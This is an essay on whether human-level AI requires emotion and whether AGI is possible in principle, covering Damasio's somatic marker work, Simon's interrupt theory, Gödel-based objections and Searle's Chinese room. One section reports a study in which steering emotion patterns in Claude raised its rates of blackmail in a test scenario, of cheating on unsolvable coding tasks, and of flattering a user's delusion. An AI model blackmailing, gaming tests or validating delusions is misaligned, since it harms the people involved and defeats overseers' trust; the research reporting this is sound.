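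| Chatbot that apologises | Unknown | Some evidence in one model | Yes, in words | Yes, from text | Yes, during a task |

A thermostat passes a crude version of the test for goals, because it runs the heating for longer to reach the same temperature if somebody opens a window. Many people would hesitate to call this a goal, but whether it counts as one matters little here, since the thermostat has no other priorities that an emotion could rearrange.

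Deep Blue is a little harder to classify. When its estimate of its position dropped suddenly, it could spend much longer on the move, an allowance its engineers called "panic time". This state arose in a fitting situation and changed what the machine did, so it meets part of the definition of a functional emotion. But it changed only how long the search lasted, whereas the hiker's fear affects her attention, body and plans all at once.

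Blunted affect is a psychiatric term for reduced expression in the face, voice and gestures, and it is common in schizophrenia. People who have it often report feelings about as strong as anyone else's. Since people can feel emotions they don't show, a flat voice is not a good reason to infer that a machine feels nothing.

Data, the android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, is probably the best-known picture of human-level intelligence without emotion. For most of the series he insists that he has no feelings, yet he wants to become more human, looks after a cat and risks himself for his crew. He explains friendship by saying that his mental pathways get used to certain inputs and miss them when they are absent. That sounds a lot like a functional emotion, though according to the story he lacks the feeling.

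A chatbot's apology is a display, like the word "sorry" on a parking machine that has rejected a card. The psychologist Alan Fridlund argued that even human facial expressions are better understood as signals of what we are about to do than as readouts of what we feel. By that standard, an apology is informative if the chatbot then checks its work more carefully, whether or not it feels regret.

None of the tests for functional emotion, display, recognition and goals requires a system to feel anything, so a machine could pass all four without felt emotion. Some philosophers would disagree about a machine whose internal states did everything human emotions do, because they think feeling is nothing more than having such states. Their view still allows a system with much simpler functional emotions to feel nothing.

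### What emotional-intelligence tests measure

Language models do well on the written tests psychologists use to measure people's understanding of emotions. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) tested six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, on five of these tests. Each model took each test ten times in separate conversations. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the people in the original studies of the tests. All six models are old by late-2026 standards.

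One question describes an unpleasant supervisor who leaves Alfonso's workplace and asks whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Other questions ask for the best way to handle an emotion. The comparison with people is rough because two of the human samples were Australian undergraduates and a third was made up of online workers. The researchers also left out a test of recognising emotions from nonverbal cues.

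Training on the test questions probably doesn't explain the whole result, although three of the tests have published question lists that might have been in the models' training data. The models' highest average, 86 per cent, came on a test whose questions Schlegel and colleagues could not print because of copyright. They also had ChatGPT-4 write new questions for all five tests, and 467 people took the original and new versions. The two versions were about equally difficult, and raters found that 88 per cent of the new scenarios didn't closely resemble any original one.

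An earlier experiment produced less even scores. Vzorin, Bukinich and colleagues (2024), in *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model*, gave GPT-4 most of a standard test in Russian three times, on a scale where the human average is 100. It scored 117 to 128 for understanding emotions and 103 to 110 for managing them, but only 85 to 88 for using emotions to help with thinking. The questions in that last part are about which feelings would help with a given activity and how feelings relate to physical sensations. The low score is weak evidence that GPT-4 has no feelings, because it changed its answers between runs on 40 per cent of those questions, and a later model could learn the right answers without acquiring any feelings.

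A high score shows only that the test-taker can recognize the answers in the key. Theorists decided that somebody in Alfonso's position would feel relief, and a test-taker who knows the theory can work that out without ever having felt relieved. Having emotions doesn't guarantee a right answer either, since the undergraduates got about 40 per cent of those questions wrong. Even on the copyrighted test, where test-takers read that they are irritated with their boss and choose what they would think, they score by picking a helpful thought, whether or not they feel irritated.

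### What definitions of AGI require

The DeepMind framework by Burnell and colleagues requires a system to be able to express emotion through tone of voice, interpret people's faces and voices, and reason about what they feel. None of its ten faculties is the ability to have emotions.

The framework still includes some functions of functional emotion under other names, such as attention that a sudden change can capture and the ability to choose between contradictory goals. The hiker's fear serves both functions when it makes her forget about lunch and watch the bear, but a machine could perform them in some other way. The framework also includes setting and maintaining goals, so a system without goals would fall short of it.

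Hendrycks and colleagues require less. Their test covers working out other people's mental states, classifying facial expressions and speaking in a voice that doesn't sound robotic. It also covers planning towards a specific goal, but doesn't separately test whether a system can set a goal.

### Which version makes sense

"Human-level intelligence without emotion" is coherent if it means a machine that does what capable adults do but feels no emotion, and none of the leading definitions of AGI excludes such a machine. A machine without functional emotions is also conceivable, but whether it could reach human level is a harder question. A machine that couldn't recognise emotions could exist too, but it would be below human level at some important tasks, such as running a school.

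The idea of a human-level agent with no goals or priorities is incoherent. If asked to fix a failing school, such a machine could read the attendance records, phone the parents or do something irrelevant. If nothing in the machine favours one result over another, it will either do nothing or act at random. Even a machine that only answers questions must favour good answers over useless ones.

A machine could have no goals of its own and only take on its user's, as some might say a language model does. It would still have a goal while it worked, and it would need priorities that the user never mentioned, such as repairing the fire exits before repainting the gym. People who want an AI with no goals often seem to mean one with only the goals we give it. That is reasonable to want, but it concerns where a machine's goals come from, and a machine without emotion could still have goals that nobody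 intended.

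## Whether general intelligence needs emotion

A machine that feels nothing could still meet the leading definitions of AGI. It is less clear whether a machine could meet them without functional emotions, which are internal states that affect thinking and behavior as emotions do. People who doubt it often cite patients with brain damage, some of whom lose much of their emotional response and keep their intelligence but begin to make terrible decisions. Emotion therefore seems to be part of good decision-making, and the doubters conclude that a machine without it could not match us.

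### Clever patients and bad decisions

A patient known as EVR lost most of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets, because of a brain tumour. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) reports that he still did well on tests of memory, attention and even social knowledge. But he could no longer plan ahead, and he kept choosing unsuitable friends and business partners.

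In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, the neurologist Antonio Damasio (1996) connected these bad choices with the fact that such patients also expressed and felt less emotion than their circumstances would normally provoke. He proposed that this part of the brain stores links between kinds of situation and the bodily states that came with them. Suppose a woman once lost her savings to a charming business partner. When another charming man offers her a deal, the stored link recreates some of the old state, such as a tight stomach, either in her body or only in her brain's map of it. This state, called a somatic (bodily) marker, marks the deal as bad before she has worked out the consequences, so she can drop it and reason carefully about the few options that remain. Without markers, all the options look about equally good, and she has to compare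 them by logic alone, which is slow and often goes wrong.

Damasio and his colleague Antoine Bechara tested the idea with a card game, now called the Iowa Gambling Task. A player receives a $2,000 loan of play money and turns over cards from four decks, one at a time, without knowing that the game will stop after 100. Every card wins something, but some also carry a penalty. The table shows what ten cards from each deck produce, with the penalties for deck A as given in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*

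| Deck | Win per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, from $150 to $350 | lose $250 |
| B | $100 | one, of $1,250 | lose $250 |
| C | $50 | five, adding up to $250 | gain $250 |
| D | $50 | one, of $250 | gain $250 |

The 44 healthy players tried all the decks, gradually moved to C and D, and finished ahead. The six patients with ventromedial damage kept preferring A and B until they had lost the whole loan and had to borrow more. They did badly again in a version where the penalties were predictable and the rewards were unpredictable, so they weren't simply greedy for quick wins.

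In another experiment, the researchers recorded skin conductance, which rises when someone sweats slightly from arousal. Healthy players began to respond a few seconds before taking a card from a bad deck. The patients showed no such anticipation, although they responded normally when they lost money. *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), by Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, reported that healthy players started to choose well, and to show this anticipatory response, before they could say which decks were risky. It also reported that some patients kept choosing the risky decks after working out which ones they were.

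### What the players knew

In the 1997 experiment, the researchers asked players to tell them all they knew about the game and how they felt about it. People often leave things out when they answer such open questions, especially hunches they aren't sure of. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, therefore had 20 students play the game and regularly rate each deck, estimate its average result and say which deck they would pick if they could use only one.

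At every stage, most of the students' answers favoured one of the two decks that had paid them best so far, and did so more reliably than their choices. Apart from one student who seemed to play at random, only one repeatedly chose well when her numerical estimates favoured the wrong decks, and she could explain what was wrong with those decks. Healthy players therefore don't need an unconscious bodily signal to tell them what they already know. Maia and McClelland add that this doesn't prove that conscious knowledge guided the choices, since people might report one thing and act on another. *Emotion-based learning*, a later review more sympathetic to Damasio, objects that questions about quantities miss feelings about the decks that might also help. Such feelings might help, but the game can't show that players need them if their knowledge was enough.

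The skin responses are also ambiguous. In the original game, the bad decks also have larger swings between winning and losing. When other researchers gave the larger swings to the good decks, players responded more strongly before choosing a good deck, and they chose good decks most of the time. The responses may therefore reflect how much is at stake. Damasio's group replied that the response could reflect a good feeling in one version and a bad feeling in the other. That is possible, but a player can't decide which deck to choose using only a signal that rises in both cases.

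The patients' losses may reflect difficulty in changing course more than a general inability to judge options without emotion. Deck B pays $100 repeatedly before its first penalty, so A and B look best early in the game, and a player has to abandon a habit that has been working. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people. Such patients also have trouble in much simpler tasks when the rewarded choice changes. Some can say that the rule has changed but still follow the old one, and nobody has fully explained why.

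Dunn and colleagues found reasonable evidence that the brain areas Damasio named are involved in decisions. They thought the evidence for the bodily signals was weaker, partly because few experiments had tested whether feedback from the body causes better play. Later results have added little support. *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, by Fernie and Tunney, reports that players learned the game well although their skin responses did not distinguish good decks from bad ones at any stage. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* used a different choice task, in which the odds changed over time, and also failed to support the hypothesis, though it cautions that this doesn't show the hypothesis to be false. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* concludes that conscious thinking may guide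 play more than researchers first believed.

### From patients to machines

Even if Damasio is right about people, his claim extends to machines only if nothing else could serve the function that emotion serves in us. Damage to the inner ear makes it hard for a person to walk, but a robot, which also needs a sense of balance, can get one from a gyroscope.

The card game is easy for a computer, which can keep track of each deck's net result. A program of a few lines could take ten cards from each deck, breaking even, and then take its remaining 60 cards from the deck with the best net result. It would gain about $1,500. When Damasio asked people with excellent memories to keep track of the penalties, they couldn't work out each deck's net result, so it made sense for him to look for some other way that people choose.

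Most decisions are harder than this because nobody lists the options or their payoffs. A machine that had to fix a failing school could not work through the consequences of every possible action, and would need a quick way to discard most of them. AlphaZero does this in chess, using its network's estimates to ignore nearly all possible continuations. These estimates draw on past experience to narrow the options, as somatic markers are supposed to do, but they involve no body and, as far as anyone can tell, no feeling. Good estimates are much harder to learn for schools than for chess, but the difficulty is in learning what matters, and adding bodily responses wouldn't obviously solve it.

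Damasio's theory doesn't require feeling either. He allows that a marker can work without the person noticing it, and that the brain can often skip the body and use an "as if" version of the bodily state. His patients are therefore evidence, at most, that a good decision-maker needs something like functional emotion.

### Interrupts and priorities

*Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) gives a better argument for functional emotion, one that doesn't depend on evidence from brain damage. Simon considered an organism that has many needs but can think about only one thing at a time, in a world where threats and opportunities arrive without warning. Such an organism needs a way to stop working on a goal when it has done enough, or that goal will use up all its time. It also needs a way to interrupt what it is doing when something urgent happens, as when a hiker planning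 lunch sees a bear. Simon thought this interrupt mechanism had the properties that people usually ascribe to emotion.

In 1981, Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher used similar reasoning to argue that intelligent robots would have emotions. A robot with many motives, limited knowledge and little time would need mechanisms that let a new motive disturb what it was doing. Emotional states would arise from interactions between those mechanisms, even if no engineer intended them. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) group this view with Simon's as conflict theories, in which emotions accompany interruptions and clashes between goals.

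The first part of the argument seems right. A machine running a school would have to stop revising the timetable when the fire alarm rang. It would also have to judge urgency before it had fully analysed the situation, because a full analysis might take too long. Computers are less limited than Simon's organism, since a company can run a thousand copies of a program and have one listen for alarms all day. But the copies would still share a budget, a staff and a set of corridors, so something would have to decide which job came first.

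It is much less clear that interrupts amount to emotions. A laptop stops what it is doing when somebody presses a key and dims its screen when the battery runs low, but nobody thinks it is anxious. Fear also changes what people remember and which risks they accept. A human-level agent would probably need some states with similarly broad effects, because an event such as a fire affects nearly all its other plans. Those states could reasonably be called functional emotions, but Simon's argument gives no reason to think that the agent must feel them, since it would apply equally to a machine that felt terror and to one that only rearranged its priorities.

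Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, two founders of AI, gave seemingly opposite answers. Minsky wrote in 1986 that the real question was whether machines could be intelligent without any emotions, not whether intelligent machines could have them. He later described emotional states as different ways of thinking. Anger, for instance, replaces some of a person's caution with faster, more forceful methods. On this view, a resourceful machine needs something like emotional states, because a mind that could think in only one way would get stuck.

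McCarthy advised against giving robots human-like emotions. He thought that human emotions depend partly on body chemistry, which people can't easily control and which influences what ideas come to mind. Copying this would take separate work from making a robot intelligent, and he saw no reason to do it. He also worried that people, starting with children, would treat a visibly sad or angry robot as a person, which would further complicate an already complicated society.

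Much of this advice is compatible with Minsky's view. A robot could switch between careful and hasty methods without having bad moods, and McCarthy was not arguing that it should have only one way of thinking. But he and Minsky disagreed about whether emotions come with intelligence or need to be added. McCarthy wrote that Sloman and Croucher expected too much to follow from intelligence alone. He was mainly thinking of robots whose knowledge and goals were written in logic by their designers, and developers don't build today's language models that way.

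### The claim that nobody can program emotion

In a 2018 article on the website The Conversation, researchers at Bangor University argued that AGI is impossible. They considered feeling an "absolute prerequisite" for AGI, and argued that nobody can program real emotions because nobody understands them and because emotions, unlike reasoning, have no objective.

Their argument assumes that engineers must know how something works before they can program it. This is roughly true of a formula written by hand, like the one Deep Blue used to score chess positions, but not of a trained network. Language models can translate a Portuguese lease, for example, even though nobody could write down all the rules for doing so. Developers need a training procedure that rewards the right results, and they can often supply one without understanding what the network learns.

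Researchers don't fully understand emotions, or even agree on whether they are feelings, evaluations or motivations. But this ignorance in 2018 is weak support for a claim about what people will never do, and no support if training can produce a state that nobody understood beforehand.

The claim that emotions have no objective is also doubtful. People don't usually choose to be afraid for a purpose, but fear still gets a hiker away from a bear. Nobody designed the heart either, but it pumps blood, and engineers have built devices that can do the same job.

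The premise about AGI has the least support. The researchers describe an experiment in which Chinese students at Bangor accepted or declined bets. After good news in Chinese, their first language, the students were 10 per cent more likely to accept the next bet, regardless of the risk. This is decent evidence that emotion influences reasoning, but it gives no reason to think that a machine needs the same weakness to match people at useful work. One of the sample bets offers an even chance of winning 20 points or losing 100, so it loses 40 points on average. A machine that always declined that bet, whatever the news, would do better than the students.

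The article accepts that a machine could simulate emotions well enough to manipulate people, but insists that they would be "entirely fake". That may be correct if "fake" means unfelt. But then the article's conclusion holds only if AGI is defined to include feeling, and none of the leading definitions include it. A machine could still run the school if its unfelt states set its priorities well.

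### Emotion patterns that nobody designed

Anthropic's 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that developers can produce functional emotions without programming them. Anthropic's researchers think the model acquired patterns for emotions while learning to predict human writing. Recognizing that a person is desperate, for example, makes it easier to predict what she will write next. The researchers think later training as an assistant mostly adjusted how strongly these patterns appear. That training strengthened gloomy and reflective patterns, for instance, and weakened playful ones.

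The researchers derived these patterns from stories about 171 emotions. The stories covered 100 topics, so that a pattern for fear would not just reflect a topic such as burglary, and the writing instructions banned the emotion's name and its synonyms. The recordings left out the opening of each story, where the emotion might not yet be apparent. The researchers then removed the main ways in which activity also varied during emotionally neutral conversations. The remaining patterns differed most by how pleasant the emotion was, and this difference correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of the same words. The researchers didn't find this very surprising, since words alone might produce a similar arrangement.

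The causal tests are more informative. In the blackmail scenario, adding the "desperate" pattern at only 5 per cent of the activity's usual size raised the rate of blackmail from 22 to 72 per cent. Adding "calm" at the same strength lowered it to zero. The researchers used an early version of the model because the final version too often identified the scenario as a test.

The seven programming tasks with no honest solution gave similar results. In one, the model had to add up long lists of numbers faster than its programming language allows. All the test lists happened to contain evenly spaced numbers, so the model could cheat by checking the first ten numbers and then using a shortcut formula. Across the seven tasks, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when the researchers strongly suppressed "desperate" and about 70 per cent of the time when they strongly boosted it.

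Negative emotions didn't always make the model behave worse. When the "nervous" pattern was weakened, the model blackmailed more often and expressed fewer moral doubts. Positive emotions could also do harm. When a user said that his paintings predicted disasters, the ordinary model suggested coincidence and a way to test the idea. With the "loving" pattern boosted, it encouraged him to see his paintings as a gift. With the "angry" pattern strongly boosted, the model told the whole company about the executive's affair and so lost its leverage for blackmail.

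Some of the patterns also appear where Simon would expect an emotion. The "surprised" pattern jumped when the model detected that a user had not attached a contract he had asked it to read. The "desperate" pattern rose during a long programming session when the model noted how much of its text allowance it had used, with tasks still to finish. In both cases, a change in the situation called for different priorities. The patterns may help the model adjust, but these examples don't show that it would fail without them.

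Anthropic's researchers rightly don't infer that the model feels anything. The patterns track the emotions of users and fictional characters too, so a strong "afraid" pattern may have nothing to do with the assistant. The model also has no heartbeat or hormones, which matters if William James was right that emotions are feelings of bodily change. While searching unsuccessfully for a lasting mood, the researchers trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions a character had, including in dialogues where the character hid it. It did far better than chance, but on ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. Most importantly, the experiments measured effects on behaviour, and a state could have all of these effects whether or not anything felt it.

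Dismissing the patterns as play-acting would still be a mistake. A novelist can write a desperate character without acting on the desperation, but a language model does its work by producing what its assistant character would say and do. The character's desperation can therefore lead to a threatening email that a real person receives.

Two papers from the same month found comparable patterns in other models. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), pushing a model's activity towards joy or anger changed the tone of its writing in the intended direction, according to three raters who didn't know which texts were which. Joyful text remained fluent, but angry text broke down into garbled swearing, so part of the effect may have come from simply disrupting the model. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports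 that emotion patterns changed the output of models with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters, with side effects such as Chinese words from one model and emoji from another. The two papers make it unlikely that the basic finding is peculiar to one company's model, though neither tested whether Claude's results on blackmail would recur elsewhere.

The smallest of these models has less than a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3 and is nowhere near human level, so such patterns are clearly not enough for general intelligence. They may still be necessary, but patients like EVR can't settle that for language models. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* calls it debatable whether a language model's emotional computations can teach us about those in brains, and drawing conclusions about language models from brains is no safer. A more direct test would be to suppress all 171 patterns in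 a capable model and give it a week-long job with several competing goals. If it planned as well as before, general intelligence would need less emotion than Minsky thought. If it did badly, researchers would still have to check whether they had removed something like emotion or just damaged the model's understanding of people.

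## The argument that human-level AI is possible in principle

People can argue that human-level AI is possible without knowing how to build it, because human brains already have general intelligence and seem to be physical objects. The usual argument goes like this:

1. Human brains produce general intelligence.
2. Brains work entirely by physical processes.
3. A computer can calculate, closely enough, whatever in those processes produces intelligent behaviour.
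4. So a computer could have human-level general intelligence.

The conclusion is that human-level AI is possible in principle, which would be true even if the only suitable computer were too large and expensive to be practical. Intelligence here is measured by what a system can do, as in most definitions of AGI.

To copy a head teacher's brain "closely enough", a computer would only need to run the school about as well as she does. It would not have to predict exactly what she will say next Tuesday, since small random events in her neurons might lead her to say something different if she could live the day twice. Somebody who doubts that human intelligence is general can replace "general intelligence" with "the range of abilities people have", and the argument still works.

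### Emulation and evolution

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that AI at least as intelligent as an average human will exist within centuries, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way. The premises of his emulation argument are that the human brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that emulating it will produce such AI. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce roughly how it behaves.

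Chalmers calls the brain a machine in the same sense as a heart or a kidney, a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. One could deny this by holding, as Descartes did, that a non-physical mind acts on the brain. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this one. He adds that even if consciousness influences behaviour, there is little reason to think a machine couldn't emulate that influence. He doesn't regard the matter as settled, which seems fair, but anyone who relies on this objection needs evidence that neurons do things physics can't explain.

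Predicting when human-level AI will arrive requires more support than claiming that it is possible. Chalmers himself thought in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Someone who thinks his estimate is too early or too late can still accept that such a machine is possible.

Chalmers also argues from evolution. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, then we can too, before long. Engineers should be able to get there much faster because they can plan ahead, which evolution could not. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier made the same point about flight: birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. Chalmers suggests adding that evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously", to make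 clear what an opponent would have to deny.

### Hearing only from the winners

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, pointed out a gap in the evolutionary argument. Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000 of them, everyone who can wonder how often it evolves lives on a planet where it did. So the fact that we evolved is not enough, by itself, to show whether intelligence is easy or extremely difficult to produce.

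The warning weakens the forecast much more than the claim about possibility. A single success is enough to show that physical processes can produce human-level intelligence, however lucky we were. It does not show that they usually do, just as one winning lottery ticket does not show that most tickets win.

How much evidence remains that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom use an example in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that your number is ten or lower. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from the people who exist. Before you saw your number, heads and tails seemed equally likely. A number that low was certain under heads but had a 1 per cent chance under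 tails, so you should now think heads a hundred times as likely as tails.

Other philosophers add the self-indication assumption, which is that you should favour hypotheses on which more people exist. You would then start by thinking tails a hundred times as likely as heads, and seeing the low number would bring you back to even odds. Applied to evolution, the assumption overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would be vastly more observers like us if it did. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that it would outweigh evidence of a trillion trillion to one against that view. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the assumption, because a question about biology should not be settled with almost no biological evidence.

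Anyone who relies on self-sampling alone has to look for evidence that our own existence doesn't guarantee. We were bound to find that intelligence had evolved among our ancestors, but we weren't bound to find it in octopuses. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows also evolved their intelligence separately from ours. One crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. These cases suggest that evolving complex learning from a simple nervous system wasn't extraordinarily hard, though the nervous system itself may have evolved only by luck, and octopus intelligence might not scale up to ours.

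The timing of evolution gives another clue, which the economist Robin Hanson explained with locks. Suppose people have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, some locks would normally take far longer than that, and we only hear about the people who succeed. In their attempts, each hard lock will have taken about the same time, even if one would normally take a million years, and about that much time will be left at the end. The Earth probably has a little over a billion years of habitability left, which suggests that our evolution involved fewer than eight very improbable steps. Even with seven, only 21 per cent of planets with intelligent life would have developed it as early as ours did. The same reasoning makes it likely that at most one such step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

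This is evidence against a history of hundreds of lucky accidents, but it can't show that all the steps were easy. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence appeared so late in the Earth's habitable period that it probably doesn't evolve on most similar planets. Shulman and Bostrom still conclude that the selection effect doesn't seriously weaken the evolutionary argument. They are much more doubtful about repeating evolution inside a computer. They estimated that simulating the nervous systems of the past billion years in one year would need a computer at least 10^15 times as fast as the fastest one at the time, although cleverer methods could reduce this by an unknown amount.

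### Gödel's theorem and knowing that you are consistent

Some critics accept that the brain is physical but deny that any program could match it. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a machine could apply. For any system F that includes basic arithmetic, he showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which would contradict G. So if F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, it can't prove G, which makes G true.

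The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this distinguishes people from machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the idea. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a program F captures everything I can prove in mathematics.
2. F is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem it can't prove G.
3. I can see that G is true.
4. So I can do something that F can't, and no program captures what I can do.

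The mistake is in the third step. Gödel's theorem shows me that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To drop the "if", I have to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to be me, so I would have to know that no two things I would ever accept as proved contradict each other. Hardly anybody can claim this. The logician Gottlob Frege, an unusually careful man, spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he considered evident, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to point out that they led to a contradiction.

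Penrose replied that mathematicians find and correct their mistakes, so we should trust what they have settled on. That is probably right, but being confident that a body of mathematics is consistent is different from proving it, and a program could also have well-founded confidence. Critics have also made fun of Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." It is true, and everyone except Lucas can say so without contradiction, but this doesn't show that other people have abilities he lacks.

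The limit would also matter little for most work. Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, rests on a formal system that Gödel's theorem applies to. Some true statements can't be proved in Lean, but mathematicians have still used it to check proofs of difficult new theorems.

Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, Chalmers notes, they would only have ruled out ordinary computers. Penrose thinks that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he considers them physical, so engineers could in principle build a device that used them too. His theory would need new physics, since quantum computers as we understand them can't calculate anything that an ordinary computer couldn't calculate given enough time. Many physicists also think that delicate quantum states would break down in the brain too quickly to affect how neurons fire.

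### Skill without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that expertise depends on intuition and on a background of bodily and social life that nobody could write down as formal rules. An experienced driver changes gear without consulting rules, for example, and a chess master often sees a good move before working out why it is good. Nobody can program such skill if programming means writing down rules.

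Dreyfus was largely right about the AI of his day, whose makers did try to write down what experts know. But a program needn't contain rules at the level at which people would describe the task. AlphaZero's program has exact rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but none for when to sacrifice a bishop. Turing had already answered a version of the objection in 1950, when he warned that our failure to find the rules behind someone's behaviour doesn't show that there are none. Chalmers adds that Dreyfus could accept the brain as a mechanical system that works without manipulating symbols, and a network of simple connected units is such a system.

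Dreyfus's point about the body is harder to dismiss, because an emulated brain with no senses or muscles would probably go mad or do nothing. This is a reason to give the emulation a robot body or a detailed simulated one, and perhaps a few years of experience if it starts as a child's brain. Providing these would make the project much harder, but it would add no step that a computer couldn't perform.

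### Organisms and screwdrivers

In 2022 the computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman raised a more radical objection, based on how living things find opportunities. A screwdriver can turn a screw, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Roli and his colleagues argue that nobody can list all its uses in advance or deduce the next one from the last. An organism notices a use because it has needs of its own, which come from having to keep itself alive. In their view, an algorithm can only search among possibilities its designers defined beforehand, so it could never improvise as even simple organisms do.

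The premise about screwdrivers seems right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A language model has a fixed list of tokens, just as English has a fixed alphabet, and both allow descriptions of uses that nobody has listed. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, turned Ethan Mollick's keyboard into a games console. This shows a program using an object in a way the object's maker hadn't provided for, though it doesn't show that the model has needs of its own, since Mollick had set the task.

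Roli and his colleagues could answer that real novelty requires an organism that continually rebuilds itself, and that no fixed set of equations can describe this. That would imply that a computer couldn't calculate a cell's chemistry closely enough, and they would need to identify what the calculation would miss. If they only mean that a machine's goals come from somebody else, they may well be right about today's machines, but a system can run a school well with goals set by the school board.

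### Complex systems and the weather

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith also deny that the calculation is possible. They argued in a 2022 book that computers can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can build an adequate model of a complex system such as the human brain. They said such a system's parts interact in too many ways, its environment constantly disturbs it, and the patterns in its past behaviour don't hold in the future.

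The argument goes wrong because predicting one particular complex system is much harder than producing another of the same kind. Weather, for example, is a complex system that forecasting models can't predict beyond about two weeks. If the models keep running, they still produce realistic weather, with storms of the right size in the right seasons. Similarly, Landgrebe and Smith would be right to call it hopeless to predict what a certain solicitor will say at noon on 4 May. But AGI requires only that a machine give good legal advice at that time, and the solicitor's colleagues can do that without a model of her brain.

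Landgrebe and Smith could reply that competent behaviour is itself too complex to model. They argued in 2019 that computers could not pass the Turing test because human conversation is too open-ended. But in 2025, people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human more often than they chose the real humans. Those conversations were short, so the result doesn't settle the dispute, though it considerably weakens a view that was supposed to rest on mathematics.

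*Should we be afraid of AI?*, a 2016 essay by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, calls true AI "utterly implausible". By true AI he meant machines like HAL 9000 or Data. He contrasted them with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that absorbed so much abuse from Twitter users that the company removed it after 16 hours. Floridi thought Tay worked no better than kitchen paper, which is a reasonable description of Tay but poor evidence about the systems of 2026. Calling true AI implausible is also a judgment about likelihood, so someone could agree with Floridi and still accept every premise of the argument from the brain.

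### The Chinese room

Searle's Chinese room is probably the most famous argument against thinking machines. Searle imagined himself alone in a locked room with a book of instructions in English. People outside pass him slips of paper with Chinese writing, which he can't read. He looks up the shapes, follows the instructions and passes out other shapes. The instructions are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker. Searle is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese. He concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

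According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer. The whole system of man, book and paper might understand Chinese even though the man doesn't, just as a person can understand English even though no single neuron in their brain does.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. There would then be nothing in the system that wasn't in him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that he would now contain two systems. If asked in Chinese, he could write a sensible explanation of what he had just written, but he couldn't explain it if asked in English. They argue that his own failure to understand Chinese therefore wouldn't show that nothing in his head understood it.

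Searle considered this absurd, and it does sound strange. But nobody has met a man who has memorised such a book, which might need billions of entries, so our intuitions about him are weak evidence. The systems reply seems to block Searle's inference, but it doesn't establish that the system understands anything.

Searle applied the same reasoning to emulation. He imagined the man operating water pipes and valves arranged like the neurons of a Chinese speaker, with each valve standing for a connection. The system gives the right answers, but neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Just as a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, Searle argued, such a system copies only the pattern of the brain's activity and lacks the brain's power to cause a mind.

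Whether that comparison works depends on what the simulation is for. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, but a simulated calculator gives real sums, and a simulated chess player can really beat you. Translating a lease or planning a timetable is like doing sums, because the result is information that people can use whatever produced it. Feeling pain may be more like getting wet. Searle's Chinese room argument is about whether a machine has a mind, and it starts from the premise that the machine performs well, since there would be no puzzle if the room gave poor answers.

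Chalmers sets the objection aside by measuring intelligence only through behaviour. He also disagrees with Searle about minds, arguing that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would have the same mental life.

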